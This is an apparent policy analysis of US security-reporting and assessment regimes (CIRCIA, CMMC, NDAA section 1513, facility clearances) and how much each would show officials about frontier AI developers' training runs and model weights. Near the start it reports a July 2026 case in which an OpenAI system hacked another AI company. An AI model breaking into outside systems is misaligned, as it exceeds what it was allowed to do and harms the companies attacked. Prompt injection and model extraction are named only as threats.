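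| A customer distils the model by asking it questions | Probably not | The customer has permission to use the service and compromises no system |
| The developer's own AI agent breaks into another company | Not by the developer, unless its own systems also suffer | The duty falls on the company that experiences the incident |

The last row resembles the July 2026 case in which an OpenAI system hacked another AI company. Under CIRCIA, any duty to report would have fallen on the victim, although the developer would have known far more about the cause.

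### What a report would reveal

The statute sets a minimum list of contents, and the proposal expands it. A company need supply only what is available and applicable to the incident. For a breach at a frontier developer, the fields would show roughly this:

| Field in the proposed report | What it would show about model development |
|---|---|
| Company's identity, sector and contacts | Nothing |
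| Function, technical details and physical location of affected systems | That a training cluster exists, where it is and perhaps what hardware it uses |
| Whether affected systems support intelligence agencies or hold classified information | Nothing about a commercial run, but it might show government work on the same systems |
| Dates and duration of the incident | Little, unless the company mentions that a run was in progress |
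| Impact on operations, including direct economic impact | Possibly that a run stopped, and what the delay cost |
| Known impacts on national security or public safety | Possibly what a stolen model can do |
| Categories of information taken | That the thief took weights, source code or training data, but not their contents |
| Weaknesses exploited, including product versions | Some of the software in use |
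| Security defences in place | How the company guarded the weights |
| Attackers, their methods and their malicious software | Nothing |
| Response so far | Possibly that the company paused a run or moved the weights |

No field covers how many chips a run uses, what data goes into it, how the model performs in tests or how staff use it internally. The field on affected systems comes closest to describing a run, but it could be narrowed. The statute requires companies only to identify those systems and describe their function, and the proposal adds "technical details and physical locations." Some town hall participants warned that a collection of such details would itself be a security risk, and CISA was open to suggestions for requiring less.

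The form's national security field could matter more than its position suggests, because a complete answer would presumably mention any dangerous abilities that a stolen model had shown in the developer's own tests. CISA could also subpoena this information, since the statute allows it to demand what it needs to assess the potential impact on national security. But it could do so only after a company had failed to report and then failed to respond adequately to a request for information.

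CISA must also make the information in each report available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. The President or a designee decides which agencies qualify, and these could include an office that evaluates AI models.

### Limits on the government's use of reports

Any federal agency that receives the information may use it only for purposes that the statute lists:

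- cybersecurity, including identifying threats and weaknesses
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism or the use of a weapon of mass destruction
- responding to a serious threat to a child
- preventing or prosecuting crimes that arise from the reported incident, and certain others such as espionage and theft of trade secrets

Unlike both of the Pentagon clause's sharing provisions, CIRCIA contains no general permission for national security purposes. An agency that only wanted to know how far a developer had progressed would have no obvious ground for using the report. It would have a better case if it feared that the thief would use the model to help build a weapon.

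The statute also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information to regulate the company that reported it, including through enforcement action. This protection has several gaps:

- The ban covers only information that a government obtained "solely" through reports made directly to CISA. A regulator that learned the same facts elsewhere could act on them, as CISA explained in its 2024 notice.
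- It does not apply to an agency that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA.
- Reports may inform the writing and implementation of cybersecurity regulations.
- Information that CISA obtains by subpoena can go to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the company. A company that answers the earlier request for information keeps its protection, so it has a strong reason to reply before a subpoena arrives.

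A Pentagon contractor that uses CIRCIA's exception for duplicate reports could lose the law's protection against regulatory use of what it reports. The exception excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it already sends another agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule, and if that agency has a sharing agreement with CISA. The 2024 proposal identified no existing reporting rule that would qualify. In September, the National Cyber Director said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If the Pentagon's rule did qualify, a developer could report only to the Pentagon, which would forward the report to CISA. On a plain reading, the ban on regulatory use would not cover that report, because the developer would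 not have sent it directly to CISA.

Outsiders would have little access to the reports. The U.S. Code exempts them from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from similar state and local laws. Submitting a report does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, and CISA must hide the victim's identity when it shares information with the public or with infrastructure operators.

Nobody may sue a company merely for submitting a report. Courts and regulators cannot admit the report as evidence, and opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand it. The same protection covers drafts and other documents the company created solely for reporting. It does not cover server logs, staff emails or an investigator's findings that would have existed anyway. Someone harmed by a breach could still sue the company and obtain those records.

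### Do protected companies report more candidly?

The argument for these limits is that companies would disclose less without them. The most useful report a company could write in the first three days would admit that a server had gone unpatched for months, or that nobody knew how many copies of the weights existed. If a regulator or a plaintiff could use those admissions, the company's lawyers would try to remove them. The government would then receive a less informative report, and other developers would miss a warning. On this view, officials give up very little by accepting the limits, because companies would otherwise have left the admissions out.

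Critics can reply that companies would have written some of those sentences anyway, since the law requires the report and lying in it is a crime. A regulator who read that a developer had ignored a known weakness would have to find the evidence again without relying on the report. How much this hinders the regulator depends on its other powers. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's systems themselves, but frontier developers have no such federal supervisor, so a report to CISA might be the only detailed account of a breach that any federal official saw. The use limit would therefore remove more evidence in AI than in banking, unless developers also had to report under separate rules written for them.

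The evidence for either side is mostly indirect, and nobody can test the argument on CIRCIA itself until companies start to report. Supporters can point to aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976 and now receives tens of thousands each year. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use them for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. But most of the reports come voluntarily from individual pilots and other aviation workers, who have less at stake than a company that has lost its most valuable asset.

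GAO's audit of the breach reports companies filed with the Pentagon found that many lacked basic information. Officials told the auditors that companies rarely know much after three days, which CIRCIA's protections would not change. Cautious lawyers might also have withheld information, since the Pentagon's clause does not ban regulatory use of the reports, but the officials' explanation is simpler.

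Experience with voluntary reporting suggests that confidentiality alone does not bring in enough reports. Mascellino notes that a separate federal programme can already shield information that companies volunteer to CISA from public disclosure. Congress still decided to make reporting mandatory. This supports compulsory reporting, but it is little evidence of whether companies that must report will give more detail when they trust that their reports will stay confidential.

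CIRCIA should eventually supply some data to help show how often companies failed to report. CISA must tell Congress each year how many information requests and subpoenas it issued, and must brief congressional leaders monthly on the number of reports. Somebody would have to compare the reports with what investigators later found to measure how candid they were.

### Borrowing the protections for a funding agreement

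An agency that paid for a developer's security could copy CIRCIA's list of permitted uses for reports into the agreement and bind itself to that list. Some of CIRCIA's other protections need a statute, because a contract cannot create a new exemption from freedom-of-information law, stop a state regulator from using a report, or keep the report out of a private lawsuit.

The agreement could instead require the developer to send its reports to CISA. The statute also protects voluntary reports of incidents that companies don't have to disclose, according to the U.S. Code. A developer could therefore agree to report near misses, such as an intruder caught just outside the servers that hold the weights, and CISA could pass the information to the funding agency. A court might not consider a report voluntary if a contract required it, so both sides would want a legal opinion first.

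The funding agency would also have to accept the limits on how the reports can be used. It could use them to improve the developer's defences or warn other labs, but it might not be able to use them to show that the developer had broken the terms of its funding. To check compliance, it would need a separate source of information, such as an outside assessment of the developer's security.

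## Security assessments of contractors and their extension to AI

Defence contractors already face outside assessments of their security. A contractor that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) for the Pentagon must meet a published standard, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) determines who checks that it does. Because the checks follow a schedule, they could regularly show officials how a developer protects its models. But a contractor can keep most of its network out of the assessment, and in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its plan to have outside assessors do more of the checks. Congress has ordered a security framework for AI, to be built on CMMC, that covers model weights, training data and source code.

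### The 110 requirements and the three levels

The standard is Special Publication 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Pentagon still uses its second revision, which has 110 requirements in 14 groups. Some concern software, such as encrypting CUI before it crosses the internet. Others concern people and buildings, such as screening staff before giving them access and escorting visitors. NIST wrote the standard for information whose disclosure would do serious harm, one level below catastrophic harm. The requirements deal mainly with secrecy and much less with sabotage, which also threatens a training cluster.

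A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet, so the score can fall well below zero. CMMC sorts contractors into levels according to the information they hold. The lowest level covers federal contract information, which is nonpublic contract material that needs only basic protection.

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
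|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones | The contractor | Every year |
| 2 (Self) | CUI in some contracts | All 110 | The contractor | Every three years |
| 2 (C3PAO) | CUI in most contracts, under the original plan | All 110 | An accredited private firm | Every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programmes | All 110, plus 24 tougher ones | A Pentagon team | Every three years |

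The private firms are called certified third-party assessment organisations, or C3PAOs. Each contractor chooses and pays the firm that assesses it, much as a company hires its financial auditor. The Pentagon team is the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

### What assessors examine and what the Pentagon receives

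NIST's companion guide breaks the 110 requirements into 320 narrower points, which assessors can check by examining documents, interviewing staff and running tests. The main document is the system security plan, which describes where the system begins and ends and how the company meets each requirement. An equipment inventory and a network diagram accompany the plan. An assessor might read that departing employees lose access the same day, ask an administrator how that works, and then look up the account of somebody who left last month.

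An assessor who did this on a training cluster would learn a good deal about it, but the Pentagon would learn much less. Under the programme's rule, Part 170 of Title 32, a C3PAO uploads the result for each point, the name and version of the security plan, and a list of the evidence files. Each file is listed with a hash, a digital fingerprint that would change if anybody altered the file. The contractor keeps the files themselves for six years. Officials therefore receive the results and can detect later tampering, but they do not routinely receive the network diagram.

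Officials see more when they carry out the assessment themselves. A separate contract clause, which became DFARS 252.240-7997 in February 2026, covers two kinds of government assessment. A "Medium" assessment is mostly a document review, while a "High" assessment also includes verifying that the security measures work. Before its renumbering, the clause required contractors to give officials access to the facilities, systems and staff needed for either kind. It also classed extra documentation from a High assessment as controlled unclassified information (CUI) for the Pentagon's internal use. That protects the contractor's secrets from outsiders, but unlike CIRCIA, the clause does not ban using the findings to regulate the company.

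In the February reorganisation, the Pentagon also dropped a standalone self-assessment clause because CMMC already required self-assessments, and it limited the renumbered clause to government-run assessments, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record kept by the compliance company Secureframe.

### How an enclave keeps a network out of scope

CMMC assessments cover individual information systems. The final contract rule (Federal Register, 2025) gives each assessment its own identifier and links it to a particular contractor information system. A company can therefore hold a certificate for one small system while its other systems remain unassessed.

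Many contractors arrange their networks with this in mind. They build an enclave, a separate set of machines and accounts where all the CUI stays, and have only the enclave assessed. The steps are roughly these:

1. The company works out where CUI enters, who needs it and where it goes.
2. It sets up separate machines, often rented from a cloud provider that meets the government's standard, and gives accounts only to the staff who do the government work.
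3. It blocks the paths by which CUI could leave, such as email, shared drives and ordinary laptops.
4. It writes the security plan and the network diagram for the enclave.

A machine outside the enclave is out of scope if it cannot process, store or transmit CUI, provides no security for the machines that do, and is separated from them by a physical or logical barrier, such as a firewall or a separate network. The company doesn't have to list such a machine in its inventory or draw it on the diagram, but it should be ready to explain why CUI cannot reach the machine.

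Some companies misjudge the second condition. If staff log in to the enclave through the same identity service they use for everything else, that service protects CUI, so the assessor will examine the relevant parts of it. The same applies to a shared system that collects security logs. According to Secureframe, the Pentagon added a section on scoping to its guidance in the spring of 2026, well after the programme began, because contractors kept misunderstanding scoping.

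### A training cluster outside the enclave

Suppose a frontier developer agrees to adapt its best commercial model to military maintenance, using repair records that the Pentagon has marked as CUI. The developer builds an enclave for 30 engineers, copies the model's weights into it, and trains the copy there on the records. Nothing that contains government data leaves the enclave. The original weights stay on the main network, next to the cluster where the company is training its next model.

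An assessor would examine the 30 accounts, the machines they reach and the barrier around them. All 110 requirements would apply to the copy inside the enclave because it shares machines with CUI. Nobody would check the security of the original commercial weights on the main network, so a thief could take them the day after the enclave received a perfect score without making that score inaccurate.

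The assessor would learn almost nothing about the training cluster. The size of the weights file would reveal roughly how many parameters the finished model has, and staff might mention where it came from. But the next training run, its data and its purpose would all be on the other side of the barrier.

CMMC has good reasons to let a contractor limit the assessment to an enclave. Its purpose is to protect the government's information, and assessing a company's whole network because it held a few marked files would be very expensive and would drive some suppliers away. An enclave also improves security, since fewer people and machines can reach what is inside. The arrangement suits an ordinary contractor whose most sensitive files belong to the Pentagon, but an AI developer's most sensitive files are usually its own, and it can leave them outside the enclave.

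### The July suspension

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases (SmallGovCon, *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, 2026). Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have started on 10 November 2026 and made C3PAO certificates a common condition of new contracts that involve CUI.

On 13 July 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suspended the move to Phase 2 and the later milestones. A companion memorandum from Michael Duffey, who runs purchasing, told officials to remove C3PAO and DIBCAC requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) allowed them to wait until the next option period or routine modification to change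 existing contracts. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) called the suspension a surprise reversal after rulemaking that went back to 2019.

The Pentagon's stated reasons were cost and a shortage of assessors. Secureframe reports that officials cited estimates of about $593,800 for a small firm to obtain third-party certification and $388,600 for it to assess itself, so removing the outside assessor would save just over a third of the cost. The shortage is the stronger reason. The Pentagon counted more than 120,000 affected small businesses and roughly 100 approved assessors, or about 1,200 businesses per assessor if all of them needed a certificate. By March, only 1,074 organisations had a Level 2 certificate. GAO had already warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of the private assessors it relied on.

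Neither reason applies much to frontier developers. A company that spends billions of dollars on training can easily afford an assessment, and there are so few of these companies that a handful of assessors could handle them all. But the suspension makes no exception for a contractor's size or the value of what it holds, so a leading AI developer may now assess itself, just as a small machine shop may.

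### How much a self-assessment is worth

Self-assessment is a weaker check, although contractors can be penalized for lying. In June 2026, the Navy contractor LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had claimed payment while failing to meet its security requirements. DIBCAC had scored the company at minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110, according to Secureframe. The alleged failures lasted almost four years. One settlement cannot show how common such cases are, but it shows how far below the standard a contractor can fall before anyone acts.

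Honest mistakes are probably the larger problem. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* notes that inaccurate scores can lead to claims under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government. It adds that the suspension may raise this risk because officials now depend on what companies report about themselves. The legal risk may encourage some contractors to be more careful.

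During the suspension, the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments and government-led evaluations, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Secureframe notes that the July memorandum does not require large contractors to drop the conditions they have set for their own suppliers, so an AI developer that sold its model through one of these contractors might still need a certificate from a C3PAO.

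### The position in December

The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review CMMC and about two more weeks to write its report. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the seven questions the task force asked industry, including which controls do most to protect CUI in practice and whether self-assessment improves security at all. The task force received about 1,100 responses, and more than half of the respondents supported the pause.

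Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems. In early December the suspension still appeared to be in force, with no sign of a replacement rule. Throughout the suspension, contractors still had to meet the 110 requirements and report breaches within 72 hours.

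SC Media reports that Davies wants the framework to become more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time. If that means automated monitoring, officials could learn more about a contractor's systems than they would from a visit every three years, but only if the contractor has to share the results with them.

Congress may also help to pay for assessments. According to the National Law Review, the Senate Armed Services Committee advanced a bill with grants of up to $100,000 towards the direct costs of third-party Level 2 certification. The grants would total $50 million and are intended for small businesses and newcomers, according to Secureframe. The bill stalled in the Senate in July. The grants would spend public money on the inspection itself, but companies would still pay for most of the security.

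Civilian agencies are also moving towards self-assessment. Their proposed rule on CUI would use a newer revision of the NIST standard, but contractors would attest to their own compliance, with no routine outside assessment.

### What section 1513 orders

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI. The Pentagon must then impose the framework on contractors by amending the DFARS or by "other similar action". As far as feasible, the framework must extend existing programmes, and the law names CMMC as one of them.

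The technology it covers is any AI system that the Pentagon acquires, together with all the components involved in developing and deploying it. The definition lists:

- source code
- the numerical parameters of the trained system, including model weights
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it
- the data used to develop it
- software for evaluating whether it is trustworthy

None of these has to be CUI, which is the largest change from the existing rules. Under those rules, the weights of a general-purpose commercial model probably don't count as protected information. The third item also covers the design knowledge behind a model.

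Section 1513 binds any company that has "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology. The wording is broad enough to cover the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon used for its 2025 awards to frontier developers. It can also bind a cloud company that hosts the model under a Pentagon agreement. A developer that reaches the Pentagon only through a reseller may have no such agreement of its own, and the Pentagon would have to require the reseller to pass the duty on to the developer. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, expects the requirements to reach deep into the supply chain in this way.

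The strictest rules apply to the most capable systems, because those are likely to interest the most skilled attackers. The highest level of protection must be similar to that of national security systems, the government's networks for intelligence, weapons and classified information. This is far more demanding than the 110 requirements and closer to the upper levels of RAND's scale for protecting model weights, although the law does not mention that scale.

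Section 1513 does not specify who pays. It requires the framework's implementation plan to identify "resource requirements and funding mechanisms", so a subsidy is possible but not guaranteed. When the Pentagon writes the contract rules, it must weigh their costs and benefits, including their effect on American technological leadership. It must also weigh how much the rules would slow AI development against the security gained. A developer that objected to a ban on remote access to weights, for example, could use this clause to argue that the delay to its research outweighed the risk.

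### No deadline, and little public progress

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's client alert, points out that the only fixed date was 16 June 2026, the deadline for a status update to Congress. CMMC began with a provision in the defence law for fiscal 2020 and did not appear in contracts until late 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would take effect around 2031.

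The update goes to congressional committees, which need not publish it. Secureframe's record of CMMC changes runs to late August 2026 and mentions neither an AI framework nor a draft rule for one. The suspension has made the job harder because the Pentagon is supposed to extend a programme it is still redesigning. Freshfields had predicted that CMMC was unlikely to be abandoned, which may still prove right. For now, though, an AI framework built on CMMC would rely mostly on self-assessment.

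A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required the Pentagon to adopt a policy within 180 days for securing the AI it uses, and to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well its practices work. The policy must deal with threats such as tampering, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and model extraction, which would include distillation. Section 1512 places its duties on the Pentagon and orders no change to contracts, so it would affect developers mainly through what officials later chose to ask of them.

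### Whether section 1513 closes the enclave gap

If the Pentagon has acquired a model, the rules probably apply to every copy of its weights, because the definition covers the system's weights wherever they are and however they are marked. A developer could no longer put one copy in an enclave and leave an identical copy outside the rules. The developer might argue that the Pentagon acquired only the copy it received, but the words "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle" make that argument difficult, although the Pentagon must by law also tailor its requirements narrowly.

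Other cases are less clear:

| What is on the developer's main network | Would section 1513 cover it? |
|---|---|
| The original weights of a model that the Pentagon has acquired | Probably |
| The commercial model that the developer adapted for the Pentagon | Probably, as a component used in development |
| A model that the Pentagon uses only through an ordinary subscription | Unclear, because the section does not define "acquired" |
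| A new model still in training, with no Pentagon agreement | No, but code and data reused from an acquired model might be |
| A model that the developer keeps for internal use | No, with the same exception |

The fourth row matters most for visibility into training. Developers usually finish a model before they sell it, so under a purchase agreement the duty to protect the model would begin after the training run was over. An agreement that funded the development of a new model could cover the run while it was under way.

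Reused components might partly fill this gap. Developers rarely write their training software from scratch for each model, and they reuse much of their data. If the Pentagon bought last year's model, the code that trained it would be covered technology, and the same code may now be running on the cluster that trains this year's model. A strict reading would bring that cluster into the assessment. The developer could reasonably object that the rules must be narrowly tailored, and the Pentagon has not published an answer.

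### What an assessor of weight security would learn

If the framework did bring a training cluster into scope, the cluster's size would be hard to hide from a C3PAO or Pentagon team assessing it. The equipment inventory would show how many AI chips it had, and the network diagram would show how they were connected.

The size of the training run is harder to work out, because it also depends on how long and how efficiently the chips run. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days and a third as many in 30 days. An assessor who saw only the inventory could calculate the maximum number of operations the cluster could perform in a given time, but would not know whether it was doing one large run or several small ones.

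An assessor might accidentally learn details of a developer's projects. To check who can copy a model's weights, the assessor has to look at access lists and logs, which may contain project names, the dates of saved checkpoints and the teams involved. An access group called "cyber-agent-training" would reveal something about a training run's purpose. But a developer can give its projects meaningless names, as many companies do, and the assessor doesn't need to ask what they stand for.

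Test results are the information a security assessment is least likely to reveal. Section 1513 covers the software used to evaluate a model, so an assessor might check that only approved staff could alter that software, but would not need to read the scores to do so. The Pentagon is seeking information about model performance through a different part of the same law, which sets up a team to assess AI models, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

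The three-year gap between CMMC assessments would limit what they could cover at an AI developer, which could start and finish several generations of models in that time. In the yearly affirmations between assessments, the company confirms that it still complies but does not say what it is training.

Continuous monitoring could show officials more than a C3PAO's assessment does. Section 1513 requires the framework to cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and to evaluate commercial monitoring products. A monitoring tool on a training cluster records which machines are busy and how much data moves between them. An analyst could use that record to see roughly when a run started and ended and how much of the cluster it used, without opening any files. If the developer or a private monitoring firm kept the record and told the Pentagon only whether the cluster met the standard, officials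 would learn little more than they do from a C3PAO. If the Pentagon received the record, officials could follow the run as it happened. Section 1513 lets whoever writes the framework decide who receives the record.

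## Facility clearances and accredited secure sites

CMMC and the AI framework that Congress ordered mainly concern unclassified information. A company that wants access to classified information needs a facility clearance, an official decision that it may have such access up to a certain level. A cleared company is subject to recurring government inspections and a long list of reporting duties, many of which apply even when no breach has occurred.

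A frontier developer might need a clearance to do classified work, receive classified warnings about the hackers targeting it, or use a government site that also held secrets. Part 117 of Title 32, the rule for cleared companies, applies to grants and other agreements as well as contracts, according to the eCFR. A security subsidy would therefore bring the duties in Part 117 if the developer needed access to secrets to use the subsidy. A developer that wanted only threat intelligence might instead be able to join a separate Department of Homeland Security programme for critical infrastructure, which does not confer a full facility clearance.

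### How a company becomes cleared

The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor a company for a clearance. The company cannot apply for itself, but it can be sponsored while it is still bidding for the work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, then handles most cases. It oversees an estimated 90% to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

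The main steps are these:

1. The sponsor shows that the company needs access to secrets for a legitimate government purpose.
2. The company shows that it operates in the United States under US law and has a record of lawful conduct.
3. The company declares its foreign ties on a standard form, and DCSA decides whether they create an unacceptable risk.
4. The company names a senior manager with final authority over the facility, a security officer who runs its protection, and an official who looks for staff who might misuse their access. All three need personal clearances, though one person can fill more than one post.
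5. The company lists everyone else who can influence its management, such as directors and controlling shareholders. DCSA either requires them to obtain clearances or lets the board formally exclude them from secrets.

The ownership review could be the hardest step for a frontier developer with large foreign investors. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* treats a company as under foreign influence when a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm its work on a contract. The company can often keep its investors if it accepts restrictions on their role.

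The form also asks about agreements with foreign persons. Industry representatives complained in March that this question is so broad that companies spend months collecting details of irrelevant commercial deals, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from ISOO, the office that oversees the programme. A developer that rented chips in a foreign company's data centre would probably have to list the agreement. Officials could therefore learn where some of the developer's computing power was before an inspector visited, although the form is meant to reveal foreign influence, not training plans.

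A developer could limit how much of its business the clearance affects by putting its government work in a subsidiary and seeking a clearance for that subsidiary, since DCSA considers a parent company and its subsidiary separately. However, DCSA can decide that the parent also needs a clearance, at the same level or higher.

A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified material on its own premises. Many never seek it because their staff do all their classified work at government sites or another contractor's offices.

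### What a cleared company must report

The eCFR's *Reporting requirements* sets out the standing duties. Most of them concern the company's owners, managers and staff:

| What triggers the report | What the company hands over | What it might show about model development |
|---|---|---|
| A change of ownership, control or senior managers | The new names and their clearance status | Nothing |
| Talks that could lead to foreign control | Details of the negotiations | Little, unless the deal includes computing power |
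| A suspicious approach to a cleared employee, or an attempt to get unauthorised access to secrets or the cleared site | Who made the attempt and what they wanted | Which project or technique interested them |
| Adverse information about a cleared employee | Facts that bear on the person's reliability | Usually nothing |
| A change in the ability to store classified material | The new capacity or need | Possibly that a secure site is growing |
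| A loss or suspected compromise of secrets | An initial report, then a final one with causes, names and any discipline | Whatever the lost material concerned |
| Possible espionage or sabotage at any company site | A written report to the FBI, with a copy to DCSA | Possibly that someone copied weights or tampered with a run |

These duties give the government regular information about a company but little about its technical work. DCSA could know who all of an AI developer's directors are and every change in its foreign investment without knowing that the developer had started its largest training run.

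The duty to report suspicious contacts covers approaches to cleared employees and attempts by anyone to get unauthorised access to classified information or the cleared facility. It does not cover an outsider's questions to uncleared staff about unclassified work. If a developer had 30 cleared engineers and 2,000 uncleared researchers, a foreign agent could question most of the people who knew its best commercial techniques about that work, and the developer would not have to report a suspicious contact. It might still have to report the agent's activity as possible espionage.

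The duty to report espionage matters most for commercial model weights. It covers "actual, probable, or possible" espionage at any of the company's locations and, according to the eCFR, can include activity on unclassified systems. A cleared developer with reason to think that a foreign spy had copied its best commercial model would probably have to tell the FBI promptly, even if the spy accessed no government information. The Pentagon's 72-hour clause would not normally require a report of that theft.

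The duty still depends on what the company notices and how it interprets what it finds. If a criminal gang stole the weights to sell them, the theft might not count as espionage, at least until the company learned who the buyer was. Distillation by a foreign rival would be even harder to classify. The company must report promptly, but the rule sets no deadline in hours, and the first report can be a phone call if a written account follows.

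An investigation can give officials more information than the first report. Cleared companies must cooperate with official inquiries into how they protect secrets and into individual employees. They must arrange private interviews with staff and, when asked, supply personnel files and relevant security and cybersecurity records. Access logs for a researcher whose loyalty is under investigation could show which training runs that person worked on, giving officials a partial view of a commercial project.

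### How often reviewers come and what they examine

DCSA checks cleared companies through security reviews, which a company must accept to keep its clearance. Pentagon guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. DCSA usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced.

Reviewers interview staff, examine internal procedures, discuss how an adversary might attack the facility and check whether the company has fixed earlier weaknesses. According to an older DCSA description, from 2021, they also follow the company's classified work through its life cycle. For a maintenance tool built on an AI model, they could trace the work from the arrival of the first classified record to the tool's delivery, but this would not lead them to the company's next commercial model.

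After a security review, the company receives one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. About 99% of facilities meet the standard for at least a satisfactory rating, according to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*. That share is less reassuring because DCSA does not review every facility on time. GAO found that it carries out less than 40% of its required inspections.

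| Fiscal year | Completed security reviews |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 |
| 2022 | 2,775 |
| 2023 | 3,618 |
| 2024 | 4,692 |
| 2025 | 4,634 |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 are low because of the pandemic. At the 2025 rate, DCSA would review each of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities about once every 2.7 years. GAO reports that DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in 2025, including headquarters staff. Officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year that a review is late.

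DCSA would probably review a leading AI developer more often than the average contractor. It scores each facility on 17 signs of risk, and its guidance on which reviews to bring forward gives weight to foreign ownership and to priority technologies that adversaries target. A developer whose staff handled classified information only at government sites might get less attention. About 8,000 facilities are in this position, and DCSA planned 800 to 1,200 remote reviews of them in fiscal 2026.

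The weaknesses that reviewers record show that they concentrate more on procedures and training than on information systems. In September 2025, there were 1,032 open weaknesses across all facilities. About 22% concerned procedures, 20% training and briefings, 16% decisions about who may see secrets, 13% reporting, and 11% the security of information systems. A reviewer at an AI developer would be more likely to find a missed briefing than to find out how many chips a training run used.

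Between visits, the company must inspect itself at least once a year and keep a written report for the next reviewers. Its senior manager must certify to DCSA that the inspection took place and that the company has acted on the results.

A company that fails to protect secrets can lose its clearance, and must then return or dispose of all its classified material. DCSA can also invalidate a clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the agency concerned agrees. Neither penalty stops the company from training or selling commercial models, so both matter most to developers that value their classified business.

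In August 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO a plan, to be completed by the end of September 2027, to schedule reviews according to risk and deal with the staff shortage. Reviewing low-risk companies less often could free reviewers for AI developers, but it could also mean that the government accepts fewer reviews overall.

### Limits on access to commercial work

According to the eCFR, a review may extend to "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor". Reviewers may look inside a cabinet that isn't approved for classified material, as long as a company representative is present. They could therefore enter a commercial training hall to check for stray classified papers.

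Reviews serve the narrow purpose of verifying that a company protects classified information and follows Part 117. That gives reviewers little reason to open the unclassified results of a commercial model test, and the provisions on reviews do not mention a right to read such files. Even for the government's own CUI, DCSA may assess a company's protections only if the company holds a classified contract that also involves CUI and DCSA has told it in advance how the assessment will work.

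However, the provisions on reviews do not restrict what agencies may do with the findings. CIRCIA bars governments from using a company's breach report to regulate it, but the review provisions would give no equivalent protection to a reviewer's note about a commercial training site. A developer's main safeguard is to keep classified work in a separate building, on a separate network, and perhaps in a separate subsidiary, so that reviewers have no reason to enter the commercial side of the business.

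A spill, in which classified information appears on an unclassified system, can defeat this separation. GAO found that most security violations are spills and that companies report most of them themselves. DCSA recorded 815 violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025.

If a cleared engineer copied a classified repair manual into a folder that fed a commercial training run, officials would want to know which machines had held the manual, who had read it, and which checkpoints the developer had saved after the model trained on it. The developer would have to explain a good deal about the run to answer. According to ISOO, a DCSA official told the March advisory meeting that the agency that owns the spilled information decides whether a company may clean its drives or must destroy them. The developer could easily delete the manual but would struggle to remove its influence from the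 weights, so the agency might demand that it discard every later checkpoint, which could cost far more than the classified contract was worth.

### Section 393 and breaches at cleared companies

Section 393 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code adds a breach-reporting duty for contractors that hold a Pentagon clearance. It requires a report only when someone "successfully" penetrates a covered network, which is one containing information created by or for the Pentagon that the contractor must give enhanced protection. The 72-hour clause has a broader trigger because it also covers potentially adverse events.

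The report must describe the intruder's method, include a sample of any malicious software the company has isolated, and summarise the Pentagon information at risk. The statute requires rapid reporting but sets no deadline in hours. For a cyber incident on a system approved for classified work, the stricter regulation in the eCFR requires the company to report to DCSA immediately, with the same three items.

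None of those items describes a training run, unless the run was itself Pentagon work. Part 117 also repeats section 393's limit on forensic access, under which a company has to open its equipment to officials only so that they can look for stolen Pentagon information. That limit therefore applies to a cleared developer under both a regulation and a statute, even though the 72-hour clause in its contract omits it.

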